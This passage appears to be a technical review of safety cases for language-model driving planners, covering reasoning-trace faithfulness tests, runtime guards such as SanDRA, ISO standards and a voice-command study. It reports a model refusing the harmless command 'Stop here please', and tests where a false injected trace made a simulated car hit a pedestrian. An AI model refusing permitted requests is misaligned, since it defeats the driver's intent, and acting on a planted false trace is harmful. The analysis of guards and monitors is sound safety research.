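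A planner that writes a trace z and then chooses an action a from an observation o can be written as

π(a, z | o) = π(z | o) × π(a | z, o)

The last term contains both z and o, so the action may depend on the images directly as well as on the trace. In the strictest form of faithfulness that Foutter and colleagues define, the direct route disappears. In simplified form:

π(a | z, o) = π(a | z)

In Alpamayo, the component that generates the trajectory reads the images, the car's recent motion and the trace together, according to *Pruning Autonomous Driving VLAs* (2026). The trace alone would not be enough, because "nudge left" does not specify the road's curvature. The practical question is how much the trace contributes to the decision.

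Checking that a planner's reasoning trace agrees with its trajectory cannot establish whether the planner used the trace to compute the trajectory. Foutter and colleagues show that a strictly faithful planner always produces consistent traces, but a planner can also produce consistent traces while computing its actions in another way. Researchers therefore replace the trace, keep the images fixed and see whether the trajectory changes. Studies using this test reached conflicting conclusions in 2026.

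Nguyen, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *VLADriveBench*, found that changing Alpamayo 1.5's explanation could strongly affect its driving. On an empty simulated road, they replaced the explanation with one about a car ahead, and after 5.9 seconds the vehicle had travelled 20 metres less than normal. They then placed a pedestrian near the kerb and inserted the false statement that the road was clear. The vehicle hit the pedestrian in all four trials, but always stopped without the insertion. The same statement had no effect when a stopped car filled the lane.

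The same study found the opposite for ORION, another driving model. Its explanations agreed with its actions more often than Alpamayo's did, but the text influenced its trajectory regardless of meaning. Shuffling the words of an explanation that made it brake left the effect unchanged, and repeating the single word "depicts" nearly doubled it.

Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, tested four models and concluded that the link between stated reasoning and action is weak. In Alpamayo 1.5, changing the meaning of the explanation moved the trajectory at most 19 per cent as much as blanking the cameras did. The stated direction matched the side on which the trajectory ended in only 71 of 155 scenes, about what chance would give. This comparison ignored the lane, so it would have counted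 the nudge around the trash bin as a contradiction, and the true agreement is probably higher. Road curvature may not explain all the mismatches, though, because AutoVLA's stated directions and trajectories agreed in 187 of 202 scenes by the same measure.

Two further results differ on how much a planner's output depends on its stated reasoning. Chembu, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *CausalDriveBench*, gave Alpamayo 1.5 contradictory explanations and saw no change in its trajectory, but they tested only one scene. *Where Do Embodied Decisions Come From?* (2026) reports that replacing a navigation model's trace reduced the F1 score of its decisions from 72 to 12 per cent, but raised the error of its planned path only from 1.83 to 2.00 metres. A decision that the model writes as text straight after the trace may thus depend heavily on the trace, while the path depends mostly on the images.

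Nguyen et al. and Manalu et al. both found that Alpamayo 1.5 responds to the meaning of its explanation and that ORION does not, but they differ on how strongly Alpamayo responds. Nguyen et al. used an artificial simulator unlike the model's training data, which probably weakened its vision, and they describe their effects as upper bounds. Manalu et al. used real recordings, where clear and familiar images leave the explanation less influence. On this reading, the explanation matters most when the images are hard to interpret.

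That would be reassuring if the traces were right in such scenes, but an error in a faithful trace can also carry over into the vehicle's actions. Nguyen and colleagues describe this as a trade-off, since a trace with little influence on the action reveals little about the driving, while a false reason in a trace with strong influence can cause a crash. A faithful planner that misreads the officer is no safer in its next manoeuvre than an unfaithful one.

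Faithfulness can also change when a developer retrains the model. Foutter and colleagues compared versions of Alpamayo before and after reinforcement learning and found that the trajectories often improved while the explanations stayed the same or got worse. They then trained a planner to keep its reasoning consistent. On 66 scenes with hazards edited into the images, it recognised the hazard and acted on it appropriately in about five (7.6 per cent), compared with about three (4.6 per cent) for Alpamayo 1.5. The 1.6-fold improvement they report is therefore a difference of about two scenes.

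### What a trace can support in a safety case

At the red light, the planner would write that the officer is waving the car through, and the car would drive off accordingly.

| Check | Likely result at the red light |
|---|---|
| Is the reason true of the scene? | No, but only a checker that can tell whom the officer is addressing will notice |
| Does the trajectory match the decision? | Yes |
| Does the explanation stay the same if the image is slightly disturbed? | Probably, since the officer is clearly visible |
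| Does the action change if someone edits the trace? | Perhaps, but this does not show whether the reason was right |

Traces are most useful for diagnosis. A developer can search a fleet's recordings for traces that mention a traffic officer, have people label whom the officer was signaling, and look for a pattern in the planner's errors. The pattern might suggest a triggering condition, such as an officer who faces the car while beckoning traffic from the side. The developer can then stage the scene with and without that condition. This works even if some traces are unfaithful, because the evidence comes from the staged test.

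A trace can also support a partial check at run time if false alarms do little harm. For example, an alarm could make the vehicle save the recording for review, whereas an alarm that triggers emergency braking would have to be far more precise. In a safety case, the developer could claim that the monitor catches a measured share of mismatches under stated conditions. The developer would be treating the text as one more output signal, without assuming that it is the planner's real reason. The developer would have to repeat the measurement for every new model. On vehicles with planners like Alpamayo 2 Edge, which writes a trace only in some situations, the monitor would have nothing to check the rest of the time.

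The evidence does not yet support using reasoning traces to show that a planner understands a class of situations, or to justify fewer tests because its explanations sound sensible. For either use, the developer would have to show that the stated reasons are correct and that they influence the action, for that version of the model and throughout its operational design domain. Nobody has shown this for a driving model, and ISO 21448 sets no threshold for how faithful a trace must be. A guard that checks the planned path without using the trace does not depend on the reasons being correct or influencing the action.

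## Certifying a runtime guard instead of the planner

A runtime guard is a separate, conventionally engineered function that checks the planner's output and blocks or replaces unsafe actions. If the guard is good enough, the planner may not need a certificate. The developer would leave the planner at QM, assign the safety requirement to the guard and ask an assessor to certify only the guard.

Certifying a guard instead of the planner would remove most of the difficulties that come with a language model. Engineers can keep a guard short enough to review line by line, and it gives the same output for the same input. It checks only the proposed path, so like an STPA constraint, it works regardless of why the planner made a mistake. Nobody has to define good judgement or find out whether a reasoning trace is faithful. A developer who replaces the planner every month could also keep the same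 guard and the evidence for it.

Bloomfield and Rushby defend the general idea, which they call the "dependability perspective". They consider it infeasible to understand a trained model well enough to assure it directly, so they trust it as little as possible and surround it with simpler systems that engineers can assure. They contrast this with the "trustworthiness perspective", in which developers try to assure the model itself through careful training, testing and internal safeguards. They see a continuum between the two in practice.

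### The classification in TR 5469

The proposal has a basis in the technical report ISO/IEC TR 5469, *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024). The report distinguishes AI inside a safety function, AI controlling equipment that conventional safety functions protect, and AI used as a development tool. A guarded planner is the second case. A runtime guard is also an accepted kind of measure under IEC 61508, which ranks guards and protective devices after safe design and before information for users as ways of reducing risk.

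A technical report imposes no requirements, but ISO and IEC are preparing a successor, TS 22440, that will. The project description in *Artificial intelligence*, from the German standards body DIN, keeps the same separation. The comment period for the volume of examples, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3*, closed in April 2026.

ISO/IEC classifies each use of AI by its role, called the usage level. The table gives examples for a car.

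| Usage level | Role of the AI | Possible example |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Part of a safety-relevant system, and can make its decisions automatically | A neural network decides when to trigger the emergency brake |
| A2 | Part of a safety-relevant system, without automatic decisions | A network looks for signs of wear in the brake's sensors |
| B1 | Used only in development, for a function that can decide automatically | A tool generates the rules for the emergency brake |
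| B2 | Used only in development, without automatic decisions | A tool suggests test cases |
| C | Outside the safety function, but can affect it indirectly | A planner whose errors make the guard act more often |
| D | Outside the safety function, and separated so well that it cannot affect it | A voice assistant in an isolated part of the computer |

The other axis is the technology class. In class I, developers can build and review the AI under existing functional safety standards. In class II, those standards are not enough, but developers can identify additional requirements and methods to cover what is missing. In class III, no such methods are known. Parts of one component can fall into different classes. The program libraries that run a neural network may be in class I, while ISO/IEC expects the deep learning model to be in class II or III.

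According to the report, no known set of requirements would reduce the risk enough for class III at levels A1 to C. At level D, the existing concepts apply to any class. A developer who cannot say how to assure a language model therefore needs level D, but the planner probably doesn't qualify. ISO/IEC's example of level C is an AI technique that changes how often a safety system has to act (the demand rate), and each misjudgement by a planner raises that rate for its guard.

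Changing the planner can change the vehicle's accident rate even if the evidence for the guard remains valid. Suppose the planner proposes a dangerous manoeuvre once in 1,000 hours and the guard misses one in 10,000 of these manoeuvres. If the two kinds of error are independent, one dangerous manoeuvre gets through every ten million hours. With the same guard and a new planner that errs ten times as often, one gets through every million hours. If the scenes that cause planner errors also make the guard less reliable, so that it misses one in ten dangerous manoeuvres, one gets through every 10,000 hours even with the old planner.

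### ASIL decomposition

For road vehicles, the usual way to leave the planner at QM is ASIL decomposition, which Part 9 of ISO 26262 describes. Engineers replace one safety requirement with two redundant ones and assign each to a different element. They may develop these elements to lower levels than the original requirement's. ASIL D can become C and A, B and B, or D and QM. Engineers write the original level in brackets after each new one, so the planner would be QM(D) and its guard D(D). Decomposition does not change the targets for random hardware failures.

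Decomposition requires that each element can satisfy the original requirement alone and that the elements are sufficiently independent. To check independence, engineers look for common causes of failure, such as a shared power supply or camera, and for ways a failure of one element could spread to the other, such as the planner's software overwriting the guard's memory.

Both conditions are hard to meet at the red light. To satisfy the safety goal by itself, the guard has to recognise when an officer is directing the car to enter, and that requires the kind of judgement the guard was supposed to make unnecessary. The developer can limit the guard to the constraint on crossing traffic, which it can check using only positions and speeds, but the rest of the goal then depends on a planner that has no safety rating.

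The independence condition also has a gap, because the analysis covers only shared faults. A planner and a guard that rely on the same list of detected objects can fail together without any fault if a pedestrian is missing from the list. ISO 21448 covers this kind of failure, which a correct decomposition under ISO 26262 does not rule out.

Developers already pair language models with conventional checks. PlusAI uses its Guardrails layer, and Waymo uses an onboard check of physical limits and traffic law. Either check could carry the safety requirement if its developer showed that it is independent enough. However, a check against traffic law has to recognise exceptions, such as an officer overriding a traffic light.

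### SanDRA

*SanDRA* (Lin, Illing and Althoff, 2025) presents an advanced example of such a guard. It combines a language model with reachability analysis, which calculates every state a vehicle could reach within a given time.

1. Software describes the scene in text: the car's speed and lane, the weather, the traffic rules and every relevant vehicle nearby.
2. The language model returns three actions, ranked from best to worst. Each combines a change of speed (keep, accelerate, decelerate or stop) with a lane (stay, left or right).
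3. The software translates each action into a formula of temporal logic, which can express that something must hold always (G) or eventually (F). "Stop", for example, becomes FG(standstill): at some point the car stands still and remains so.
4. It adds formal traffic rules, here a safe following distance, no abrupt braking without reason and the speed limit.
5. For each step k of a short horizon h, it calculates the set R_k of states that the car can reach while obeying the combined formula φ and avoiding all predicted positions of other vehicles. An action passes if R_k(φ) is not empty for any k from 0 to h.
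6. The car carries out the highest-ranked action that passes. If none does, or if the language model answers too late, it follows a fail-safe plan that ends somewhere it can remain safely, such as the hard shoulder.

For accelerating in the current lane with the distance rule, the formula is

φ = G(a > 0.2 m/s²) ∧ G(in current lane) ∧ G(vehicle ahead → gap > d_safe)

where

d_safe = v² / (2 × 6) − v_ahead² / (2 × 12) + 0.4 v.

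The distance is based on the car braking at 6 m/s² after 0.4 seconds and the vehicle ahead braking at up to 12 m/s². If both drive at 20 m/s, the gap must exceed about 25 metres.

In a worked example, the car approaches a German junction at 7.7 m/s and the user has asked it to drive faster. GPT-4o ranks "accelerate and move right" first and "keep speed and move right" second. Both fail the safety check because the set of safe states becomes empty when the vehicle ahead blocks the way. GPT-4o's third choice, slowing down in the same lane, passes. When traffic rules are added to the check, the third choice fails too, because the car is already going too fast to restore the safe distance without braking abruptly. The fail-safe plan then brings the car to a halt.

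The main tests used simulated motorways with three combinations of number of lanes and traffic density. Lin and colleagues compared two ways of predicting what other vehicles will do. The "most likely" prediction assumes that they hold their speed, and the set-based prediction covers everything they could do within specified limits. DiLu is an earlier language-model driver without this check. The ranges cover the three settings, and the distances come from completed runs only.

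| System | Runs without a collision | Steps with fail-safe braking | Average distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiLu | 53–93% | – | 95–117 m |
| SanDRA, most likely prediction | 73–83% | 6.5–7.3% | 94–114 m |
| SanDRA, most likely prediction and traffic rules | 97–100% | 25–26% | 68–84 m |
| SanDRA, set-based prediction | 100% | 3.8–7.9% | 86–114 m |
| SanDRA, set-based prediction and traffic rules | 100% | 26–27% | 70–86 m |

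Every version of SanDRA used the same language model, so the difference in results came from the assumptions about other traffic. The check took 0.033 seconds on average, compared with 5.56 seconds for GPT-4o.

The tests alone would be weak evidence. Each run lasted six seconds, and the 90 runs of each version repeated 30 starting scenes three times. Thirty different scenes without a collision are compatible with a collision rate of up to 9.5 per cent. The mathematics is stronger evidence, but it holds only if the guard detects the other vehicles and they stay within the predicted limits. The software also cannot calculate the safe states exactly, so it uses a slightly larger set that contains them. If that set is empty, the action has no safe continuation, but otherwise a safe continuation is only likely, not certain, and the car still depends on having a fail-safe plan ready.

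### Robots, and a guard whose limits a model sets

*Safe LLM-Controlled Robots with Formal Guarantees via Reachability Analysis* (Hafez, Naderi Akhormeh and colleagues, 2025) reverses the calculation. Its guard takes GPT-4o's plan and calculates everywhere the robot might end up by following it. Overestimating this set is harmless here, because if the enlarged set touches no obstacle, the robot cannot touch one either. The guard works without equations for the robot's motion because it estimates the possible movements from 600 recorded steps.

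If the set overlaps an obstacle, the guard tries to adjust the plan. If that fails, the robot continues with the last plan that passed, which always ends in a stop. The proof of safety follows from this rule, because a robot that starts in a safe state has either a new safe plan or the rest of an old one at every step. A simulated robot and a model car in a laboratory drove without collisions, and each calculation took between 0.04 and 0.22 seconds.

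The proof assumes that obstacles don't move, that the robot senses all of them instantly, and that it is safe once it has stopped. These assumptions are reasonable for a slow robot among boxes, but all three can be false in traffic.

A guard with fixed limits has the problem that led Koopman and colleagues to micro-ODDs, since no single limit suits both snow and dry asphalt. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *VLM-CASE*, let a vision-language model set the limits instead. Every two seconds it looks at the front camera's image and labels the road surface, weather, time of day and lighting. A table converts the labels into a friction coefficient μ (0.8 for dry, 0.4 for wet and 0.2 for snow) and a visibility score. A conventional controller then drives within an envelope that requires, among other things,

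√(a_x² + a_y²) ≤ μg,

where a_x is the acceleration from braking or speeding up, a_y the sideways acceleration from steering, and g the acceleration due to gravity. Braking and steering share one budget of grip, so a car that brakes hard has less left for a bend. Poor visibility increases the required following distance.

In simulated emergency braking, the car completed all 54 runs, but with the envelope fixed for dry roads and good visibility, it completed 82 per cent overall and 9 of 18 on snow. This is good evidence that a guard should account for road conditions. It also shows the effect of an incorrect model, because a guard whose model classifies snow as dry asphalt applies the same friction limit as the fixed version. At 90 km/h, its calculated stopping distance would be about 40 metres, but the car would need about 160.

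The fine-tuned model labelled the road surface correctly in 99.43 per cent of test images, or all but about six of 1,056. All the images came from one simulator, with snow added as a texture, and even this error rate is too high for an ASIL D safety function without further protection. In this system the model only sets limits. If a developer also used it as the planner, a single misreading could lead to too high a speed and also loosen the limit that should have prevented it. The guard would then lack the independence that decomposition requires.

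A developer could restore some independence by letting the model tighten the limits but never loosen them. A conventional function would set the upper speed limit, perhaps from the temperature and the wipers, and the model could reduce it further when it detected snow. A wrong label could then slow the car unnecessarily or omit the extra reduction, but it could not override the conventional limit. However, the upper limit would have to be safe without the model's help, so the car would often drive more slowly than necessary on a cold, dry road.

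### The red light and the fire scene

Suppose the planner wrongly pulls out at the red light, the crossing lane begins 5 metres ahead, and the car must travel 15 metres to clear the junction. If the car accelerates at 2 m/s² and can brake at 6 m/s², the guard has about 1.9 seconds to start braking and still stop short of the lane, ignoring reaction times. After that, the car needs another 1.9 seconds to clear the junction, during which a crossing vehicle at 50 km/h covers 27 metres. The guard therefore prevents this crash if, by the end of the first 1.9 seconds, it has detected every such vehicle within 27 metres. If a parked van hides the side road, the guard must assume that a vehicle is coming.

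Stationary vehicles are harder for the guard to handle because the officer may be about to release them. If the guard assumes they will stay where they are, it may let the car into the path of a driver the officer has just released. If it instead allows for acceleration of up to 12 m/s², the limit in Lin and colleagues' set-based prediction, a stationary vehicle 22 metres away could reach the car's path in 1.9 seconds. The guard would then block the car whenever a vehicle was waiting that close, even if the officer had stopped that vehicle and was waving the car through.

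SanDRA's fail-safe plan is guaranteed to avoid collisions only if other road users behave legally. This assumption is workable at an ordinary traffic light, because crossing traffic has red when the car has green. When a police officer is directing traffic, what other drivers may legally do depends on whom the officer is addressing. Unless the guard can interpret the officer's gesture, letting the car obey it therefore risks a collision.

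Even perfect detection doesn't help in the next scene. The fire service has closed a street with tape and cones because a building is on fire. The planner treats a gap between two cones as a detour and drives the vehicle through at walking pace. Firefighters are working 20 metres away, a hose lies across the road, and a fire engine is due to arrive from behind.

A collision guard would not intervene when a car drives slowly into a fire cordon, because nothing is approaching the car's path and it could stop well before reaching anyone. The harm comes later, when the car blocks the fire engine or crushes the hose, and the delay may hurt people in the building. If a firefighter steps in front of the car and triggers the guard, the car stops inside the cordon, where it does the most damage.

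A developer can add a rule against crossing a cordon, but the system must then recognise a cordon made of tape, two cones or a parked police car. Recognising tape is a perception task with a testable answer, but deciding whether an arrangement of cones means "keep out" or "go round" is the judgement that the planner got wrong. If the fire service broadcast the coordinates of the closed area, a conventional guard could compare them with the car's position. That would work for a fire that has been burning for an hour, but probably not in the first minutes, when the engines are still arriving.

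### A guard needs its own model of the world

Bloomfield and Rushby trace such problems to the guard's model of the world. Any guard needs a local model, which records where things are, and a domain model, which predicts how they will move. Engineers can write the domain model themselves from braking distances and reaction times. For a drone that must stay within a permitted block of airspace, the navigation system also supplies a reliable local model, so engineers can assure the whole guard. A car's local model usually comes from machine-learned perception, and a correct check does not help if that model is wrong.

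They illustrate the danger with the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. Its sensors detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact, but the software kept changing its classification between "vehicle", "other" and "bicycle", so it never correctly predicted her path. A guard that relied on the same tracks would not have detected anyone on a collision course.

One alternative is a guard without machine learning, such as a simple emergency brake. Bloomfield and Rushby doubt that this is enough. They cite tests by the American Automobile Association in which current emergency brakes had some effect against rear-end collisions but none against side-on collisions at junctions, the type that could happen at the red light. They also report the opposing view that a guard need not recognise the many causes of an accident, because in the last second there are only a few possible responses,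 mainly braking and swerving. That argument is reasonable for collisions, but it does not apply to the fire scene, which has no comparable final moment for a guard to act in.

Their remedies add layers, such as a second perception system that can give the guard its own local model. This system can be simpler than the planner's because it only has to find objects and draw a generous box around each, without deciding whether something is a bicycle. Such a guard might have saved the pedestrian in Arizona. But nobody can confirm that the two perception systems fail independently, and the same problem affects the monitors that watch for ODD exits.

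Bloomfield and Rushby therefore recommend defence in depth, as in a nuclear power station, where a control system runs the plant, a limitation system keeps it within a safe range, and an assured shutdown system acts if both fail. In a car, the planner would be the control system. A safety system that may use AI would catch most of the planner's errors, and a conventional emergency function would be the last layer. If the planner takes an object ahead for a cardboard box and decides to drive over it, the emergency function would brake hard at the last moment. The safety system could change lanes earlier as a precaution. Modest confidence in the safety system is enough, because its purpose is only to make emergency braking rare. Bloomfield and Rushby also suggest a separate emergency function for each micro-ODD.

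This is the best available answer for collisions, and it makes the red light much safer. It works less well at the fire. The middle layer might well recognise the flashing lights and tape and stop the car before the cordon, but if it didn't, the emergency function below it would not react. The argument for accepting modest confidence in the middle layer depends on having an assured layer underneath, and no assured layer covers this case. The safety case would therefore rest on an AI component, even though the developer had called it a guard.

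### The cost of stopping

Guards also cause harm by stopping too often. ISO/IEC warns that simple limits on an AI component can restrict it so much that it only imitates the limiter, which cancels the benefit of using AI. SanDRA comes close to this when it enforces traffic rules, because it then uses fail-safe braking in about a quarter of all steps. Much of that braking is an artefact of the test, because most scenes began with the car too close to the vehicle ahead. But even when the check used set-based prediction and no traffic rules, the car complied with the rule against abrupt braking in only about half the steps.

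A developer can easily overlook this drawback because the formal version of the rule, which the guard checks, accepts a fail-safe action as a justification for braking abruptly. The guard's own emergency stops therefore never count as unnecessary, even if the driver behind would consider them so.

Bloomfield and Rushby add that the planner has to take the guard into account. A manoeuvre may be safe and still come close enough to a limit to trigger the brake, so the planner should choose a gentler one. This makes driving smoother, but engineers then can't develop the two parts in complete isolation.

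Stopping is also dangerous in some places, such as a level crossing or a motorway lane. Fail-safe planning therefore involves finding a place where the car can remain, such as the hard shoulder, but a city junction may have no such place within reach. SanDRA's set-based check covered only the next 1.6 seconds, whereas crossing the junction in the example takes 3.9 seconds. A car could pass the check, enter the junction and then have no verified option except stopping in the middle.

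The developer therefore has to analyse the guard as a source of hazards and set a limit on how often it may brake without need, as ISO 21448's emergency-braking example does. Meeting that limit depends partly on the planner, because one that often proposes borderline manoeuvres will make the same guard stop the car more often, sometimes with a truck following behind. To show that the rate is acceptable, the developer has to test the guard with the planner that will drive the car, and repeat the test when that planner changes.

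## General-purpose models from outside suppliers

To repeat such tests after every change, a developer has to know when the planner has changed. This is easy if the developer trained the model, but much harder if the planner runs on a general-purpose model from an AI laboratory, which may update the model on its own schedule and disclose little about its training. ISO's published specification for AI in road vehicles is written mainly for developers who build their own models.

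### What ISO/PAS 8800 adds

ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), extends ISO 26262 to malfunctions of AI systems and ISO 21448 to their functional insufficiencies. It also covers AI that ISO 21448 leaves out, such as an engine control unit that uses AI to optimise its performance. It is a publicly available specification, which ISO can publish faster than a full standard.

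Developers still analyze hazards under the older functional safety and SOTIF standards, and ISO/PAS 8800 applies once they have allocated a safety requirement to the AI. Werling and colleagues object that Level 3 systems lack such a requirement to start from, because the older standards are vague about how to turn a vehicle's risk limit into error rates for one component.

The main addition is an AI safety lifecycle, which runs from requirements through data, training and testing to monitoring on the road. Hawkins (2025), in *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components*, works through it for a camera function that recognises road signs:

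1. The vehicle-level analysis limits how many stop signs the car may miss per 1,000 miles.
2. Engineers derive a requirement for the detector, which must find a stop sign in 95 per cent of frames taken within 80 metres of it.
3. They convert this and two related requirements into a test score, a mean average precision of at least 0.90. The score combines missed, false and badly placed detections.
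4. They write requirements for the data. For example, the images must show signs used on UK roads and cover every viable combination of rain, fog, glare, light, obstruction and damage.
5. They train many candidate models and choose the one with the best balance between missed and false signs. People who took no part in the development create the verification data.

The images in the example came from Germany, so the engineers removed signs that don't apply in the UK. They also found too few images of heavy rain and added synthetic ones. Complete coverage is hard even for road signs. The listed conditions allow 1,728 combinations for each of the 43 types of sign, or 74,304 in total, and the collection held about 52,000 images. Not every combination is viable, but the engineers could still count the images they had.

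### When somebody else trained the model

The company that builds a bought model into a vehicle, the integrator, can't open the data in this way.

| What ISO/PAS 8800 expects | With a model from an AI laboratory |
|---|---|
| Data requirements that trace back to safety requirements | The laboratory collected its data for general use, before anyone wrote a safety requirement for the car |
| A search for gaps in the data | The integrator can only infer gaps from the model's errors |
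| Test data that is independent of the training data | The integrator can't rule out that the laboratory trained on the test recordings |
| Countermeasures against gaps, such as extra data | The integrator has to ask the supplier, or fine-tune the model if the supplier allows it |
| Verification data from people outside the development | Easier than usual, because the integrator took no part in the original training |

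Independence matters because a model can do well on test scenes it has already seen. *Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving* (Abbaspour, Patil and colleagues, 2025) describes research on two public mapping datasets whose training and test parts included the same places. Performance fell significantly when the researchers split the data so that the two parts shared no places. A laboratory that trains on large parts of the internet has probably used public driving recordings, so an integrator should test on unpublished scenes.

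ISO/PAS 8800 allows developers to start from an existing model. In Hawkins's example, the engineers begin with the weights of a network from a self-driving truck, and justify this by the similarity of the two driving tasks. They can argue this because they know what the truck's network was for. It is hard to argue the same for a general-purpose model, whose training data ranged from recipes to computer code.

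If the model runs on the laboratory's servers, much of the specification no longer applies. ISO includes the vehicle's interactions with outside AI in the scope but excludes the development of that AI, for which the specification can serve only as a reference. The integrator therefore has the least guidance on the model's development, which is also the part it controls least.

ISO is preparing a successor. *Road Vehicles — AI Safety — Part 2*, a project registered on 7 October 2026, is to contain general requirements for any AI technology. Later parts are to cover particular methods such as machine learning.

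### Value alignment in the specification

AI laboratories use "value alignment" for the broad problem of making a model behave as people would want. *I'm Sorry Driver, I'm Afraid I Can't Do That* (Feakins, Habli and colleagues, 2026), a study by the University of York and Jaguar Land Rover, reports that ISO/PAS 8800 deals with this problem in a few short sections. The study quotes the ISO definition, which requires behaviour to match both human values and what people expect the system to do. The August 2024 draft has about a page on "Alignment of intention", in an annex that imposes no requirements.

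Feakins and colleagues matched the specification's five suggested methods to existing techniques. The last column shows who could realistically apply each one.

| Method | What it could involve | Who could apply it |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial testing | Trying to provoke harmful behaviour | The laboratory in general, the integrator in the vehicle |
| Ethical framework | A structured argument that the system is ethically acceptable | Mainly the integrator |
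| Value specification | Written instructions to the model | The integrator |
| Reward modelling | Further training on human or AI feedback | Mainly the laboratory, because of the cost |
| Robustness testing | Measuring performance on a well-defined task | The integrator |

Written instructions take the least effort of these, but Feakins and colleagues regard them as unproven in safety-critical use until someone has tested them in context. For example, an instruction to obey only signals meant for this car doesn't help a planner that can't tell which signals those are.

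### Thirty spoken commands

Feakins and colleagues also tested Talk2Drive, an open-source system that lets a driver control a car by voice. The speech recogniser Whisper transcribes the command, and a language model chooses a prepared script, such as "stop" or "change lane left". In the full system, the script then operates the vehicle.

The researchers spoke the same 30 commands to the system running each of four models. Ten commands were for a motorway, ten for a junction and ten for a car park. They compared the script the system chose with the one a simple keyword rule chose. The times are measured from speech to script, except for Gemini's mean, which covers only the language model.

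| Model | Agreement with the keyword rule | Mean time | Longest time |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 17 of 30 (57%) | 1.8 s | 4.6 s |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 18 of 30 (60%) | 3.7 s | 5.2 s |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 19 of 30 (63%) | 17.5 s | 105.1 s |
| GPT-5.2 | 21 of 30 (70%) | 3.1 s | 4.5 s |

They also tried Gemini 3 Pro Preview but gave up because it was too slow.

Feakins and colleagues stress that the agreement figures don't measure correctness. The keyword rule maps "Please speed up" to a lane change to the left. All four models chose the same script, so each scored a point for a doubtful manoeuvre. GPT-5.2, however, lost a point on "Slow down and move to the right lane" because it adjusted the speed, which is the first half of the instruction.

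The models didn't receive identical inputs either, because the researchers spoke the commands again for each one. Whisper's average word error rate ranged from 9 per cent in Gemini's run to 17 per cent in GPT-5.2's. In Claude's run, Whisper returned nothing for "Slow down and move to the right lane", and the model chose to change lanes to the left. Whisper made the first error, but changing lanes on an empty transcript was a second one. A few lines of conventional code that rejected empty commands could have prevented the lane change.

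When the driver said "Stop here please", GPT-3.5 Turbo replied, "Sorry, I cannot assist with that request." The other three models and the keyword rule all chose "stop". Laboratories train models to decline harmful requests, and this looks like that training applied in the wrong place. The refusal shows that both halves of ISO's definition matter, because caution that may suit a chatbot defeats the driver's intent in a moving car. An integrator could handle this particular case by sending the word "stop" to the brakes without going through the model.

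### What thirty commands can show

Feakins and colleagues present the experiment as proof that such failures can happen, which a single refusal is enough to show. They do not present it as an estimate of how often the failures occur.

The sample is too small to rank the models. With 30 commands, 70 per cent agreement is compatible with a true rate of about 51 to 85 per cent, and 57 per cent agreement with a true rate of about 37 to 75 per cent. One refusal in 30 could reflect a true refusal rate of anything from 0.1 to 17 per cent. The three models that never refused this command may still refuse it on another day, or refuse other commands.

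The longest times measured are also limited evidence of how slow responses can be. Even if the response times are independent and conditions stay the same, 30 measurements show with 95 per cent confidence only that no more than about 10 per cent of responses will be slower than the slowest one measured. For a function that must respond within a fixed limit, an integrator needs thousands of measurements, including some at busy times and with a poor mobile connection.

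All four models are out of date, as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have since released GPT-6.2 Astra, Claude Fable 5.2 and Gemini 4. The refusal came from by far the oldest of the four, which is Talk2Drive's default model. The newer models may well avoid these errors, but an integrator would still have to check, because the study doesn't show which change to a model would remove them.

### The unfinished safety argument

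Feakins and colleagues present a safety argument in goal structuring notation, which diagrams claims and their supporting evidence. The top claim concerns a vehicle function controlled by a language model. Below it, they consider one hazardous event, delayed steering, and two possible causes, value misalignment and response latency.

For value misalignment, the developer would have to show that it selected a suitable model, evaluated it and put guardrails around it. *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025) calls safety work on the general model "upstream" and safety work in a particular context "downstream". Selecting a model requires evidence from both. Upstream evaluators ask, for example, whether a model can evade human control or explain how to make a bomb. A carmaker cannot tell from good results on those questions whether the car will stop when told to.

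Feakins and colleagues left the claim about evaluation and fine-tuning incomplete because all the models made errors, so a developer would first have to fine-tune one for the task. Fine-tuning could introduce new problems, because earlier research they cite found that it had unintended effects even when the data seemed harmless. They also left the claim about a safety monitor incomplete because it is unclear how one would work. It would have to decide whether a refusal or a lane change was appropriate, which again requires understanding the situation.

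The proposed controls for latency are computing hardware, model selection and continuous testing. The measured times were too long and too variable to support the claim, so the latency branch is also incomplete.

The argument covers one hazardous event and two causes. A complete safety case would need similar branches for wrong lane changes, hallucinations and much else. But an open branch is more useful to an assessor than a vague claim of safety, because it shows which evidence is missing.

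### Latency in the cloud and on the vehicle

Feakins and colleagues conclude that models with built-in step-by-step reasoning are "entirely unsuitable for automotive contexts". The response times support this conclusion for the systems they tested. At 100 km/h, a car travels 86 metres during GPT-5.2's mean response time and almost three kilometres during Gemini's longest.

The conclusion is wrong as a general statement. NVIDIA's Alpamayo 2 Edge, which runs on the vehicle's own computer, can write a reasoning trace and still plan a trajectory in less than 0.2 seconds, and Li Auto's Mach VLA takes 0.28 seconds. Neither figure includes speech recognition, which took 1.2 to 1.6 seconds on average in the Talk2Drive tests and accounted for most of GPT-3.5 Turbo's delay. Even excluding speech recognition, GPT-5.2 took about eight to twelve times as long as Alpamayo 2 Edge.

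Predictability matters as much as speed. If the model runs on the vehicle, engineers can keep the hardware constant, limit the length of the model's output and measure the worst-case delay. With a cloud service, the delay also depends on the mobile network and on how many other customers are using the servers. A faster model reduces the average delay, but the car can still lose its connection in a tunnel.

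The acceptable delay depends on the task. A car can wait four seconds for an answer when it is choosing a parking space, but not when it has to stop for a pedestrian. A cloud model could also help a remote operator understand a scene while the vehicle is stationary. Yuan describes such a plan at PlusAI in *The Reasoning Machine*, with the full-size model running in the cloud, where it would summarise situations for a control centre.

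For use on the truck, PlusAI trains a model with 0.5 billion parameters to imitate the large one, which has ten billion, a method called distillation. Yuan considers the large model too slow for real-time control, though he gives no response times. He also argues that a general model needs further training on truck data, because it lacks knowledge of a truck's camera positions and of how an 80,000-pound vehicle moves.

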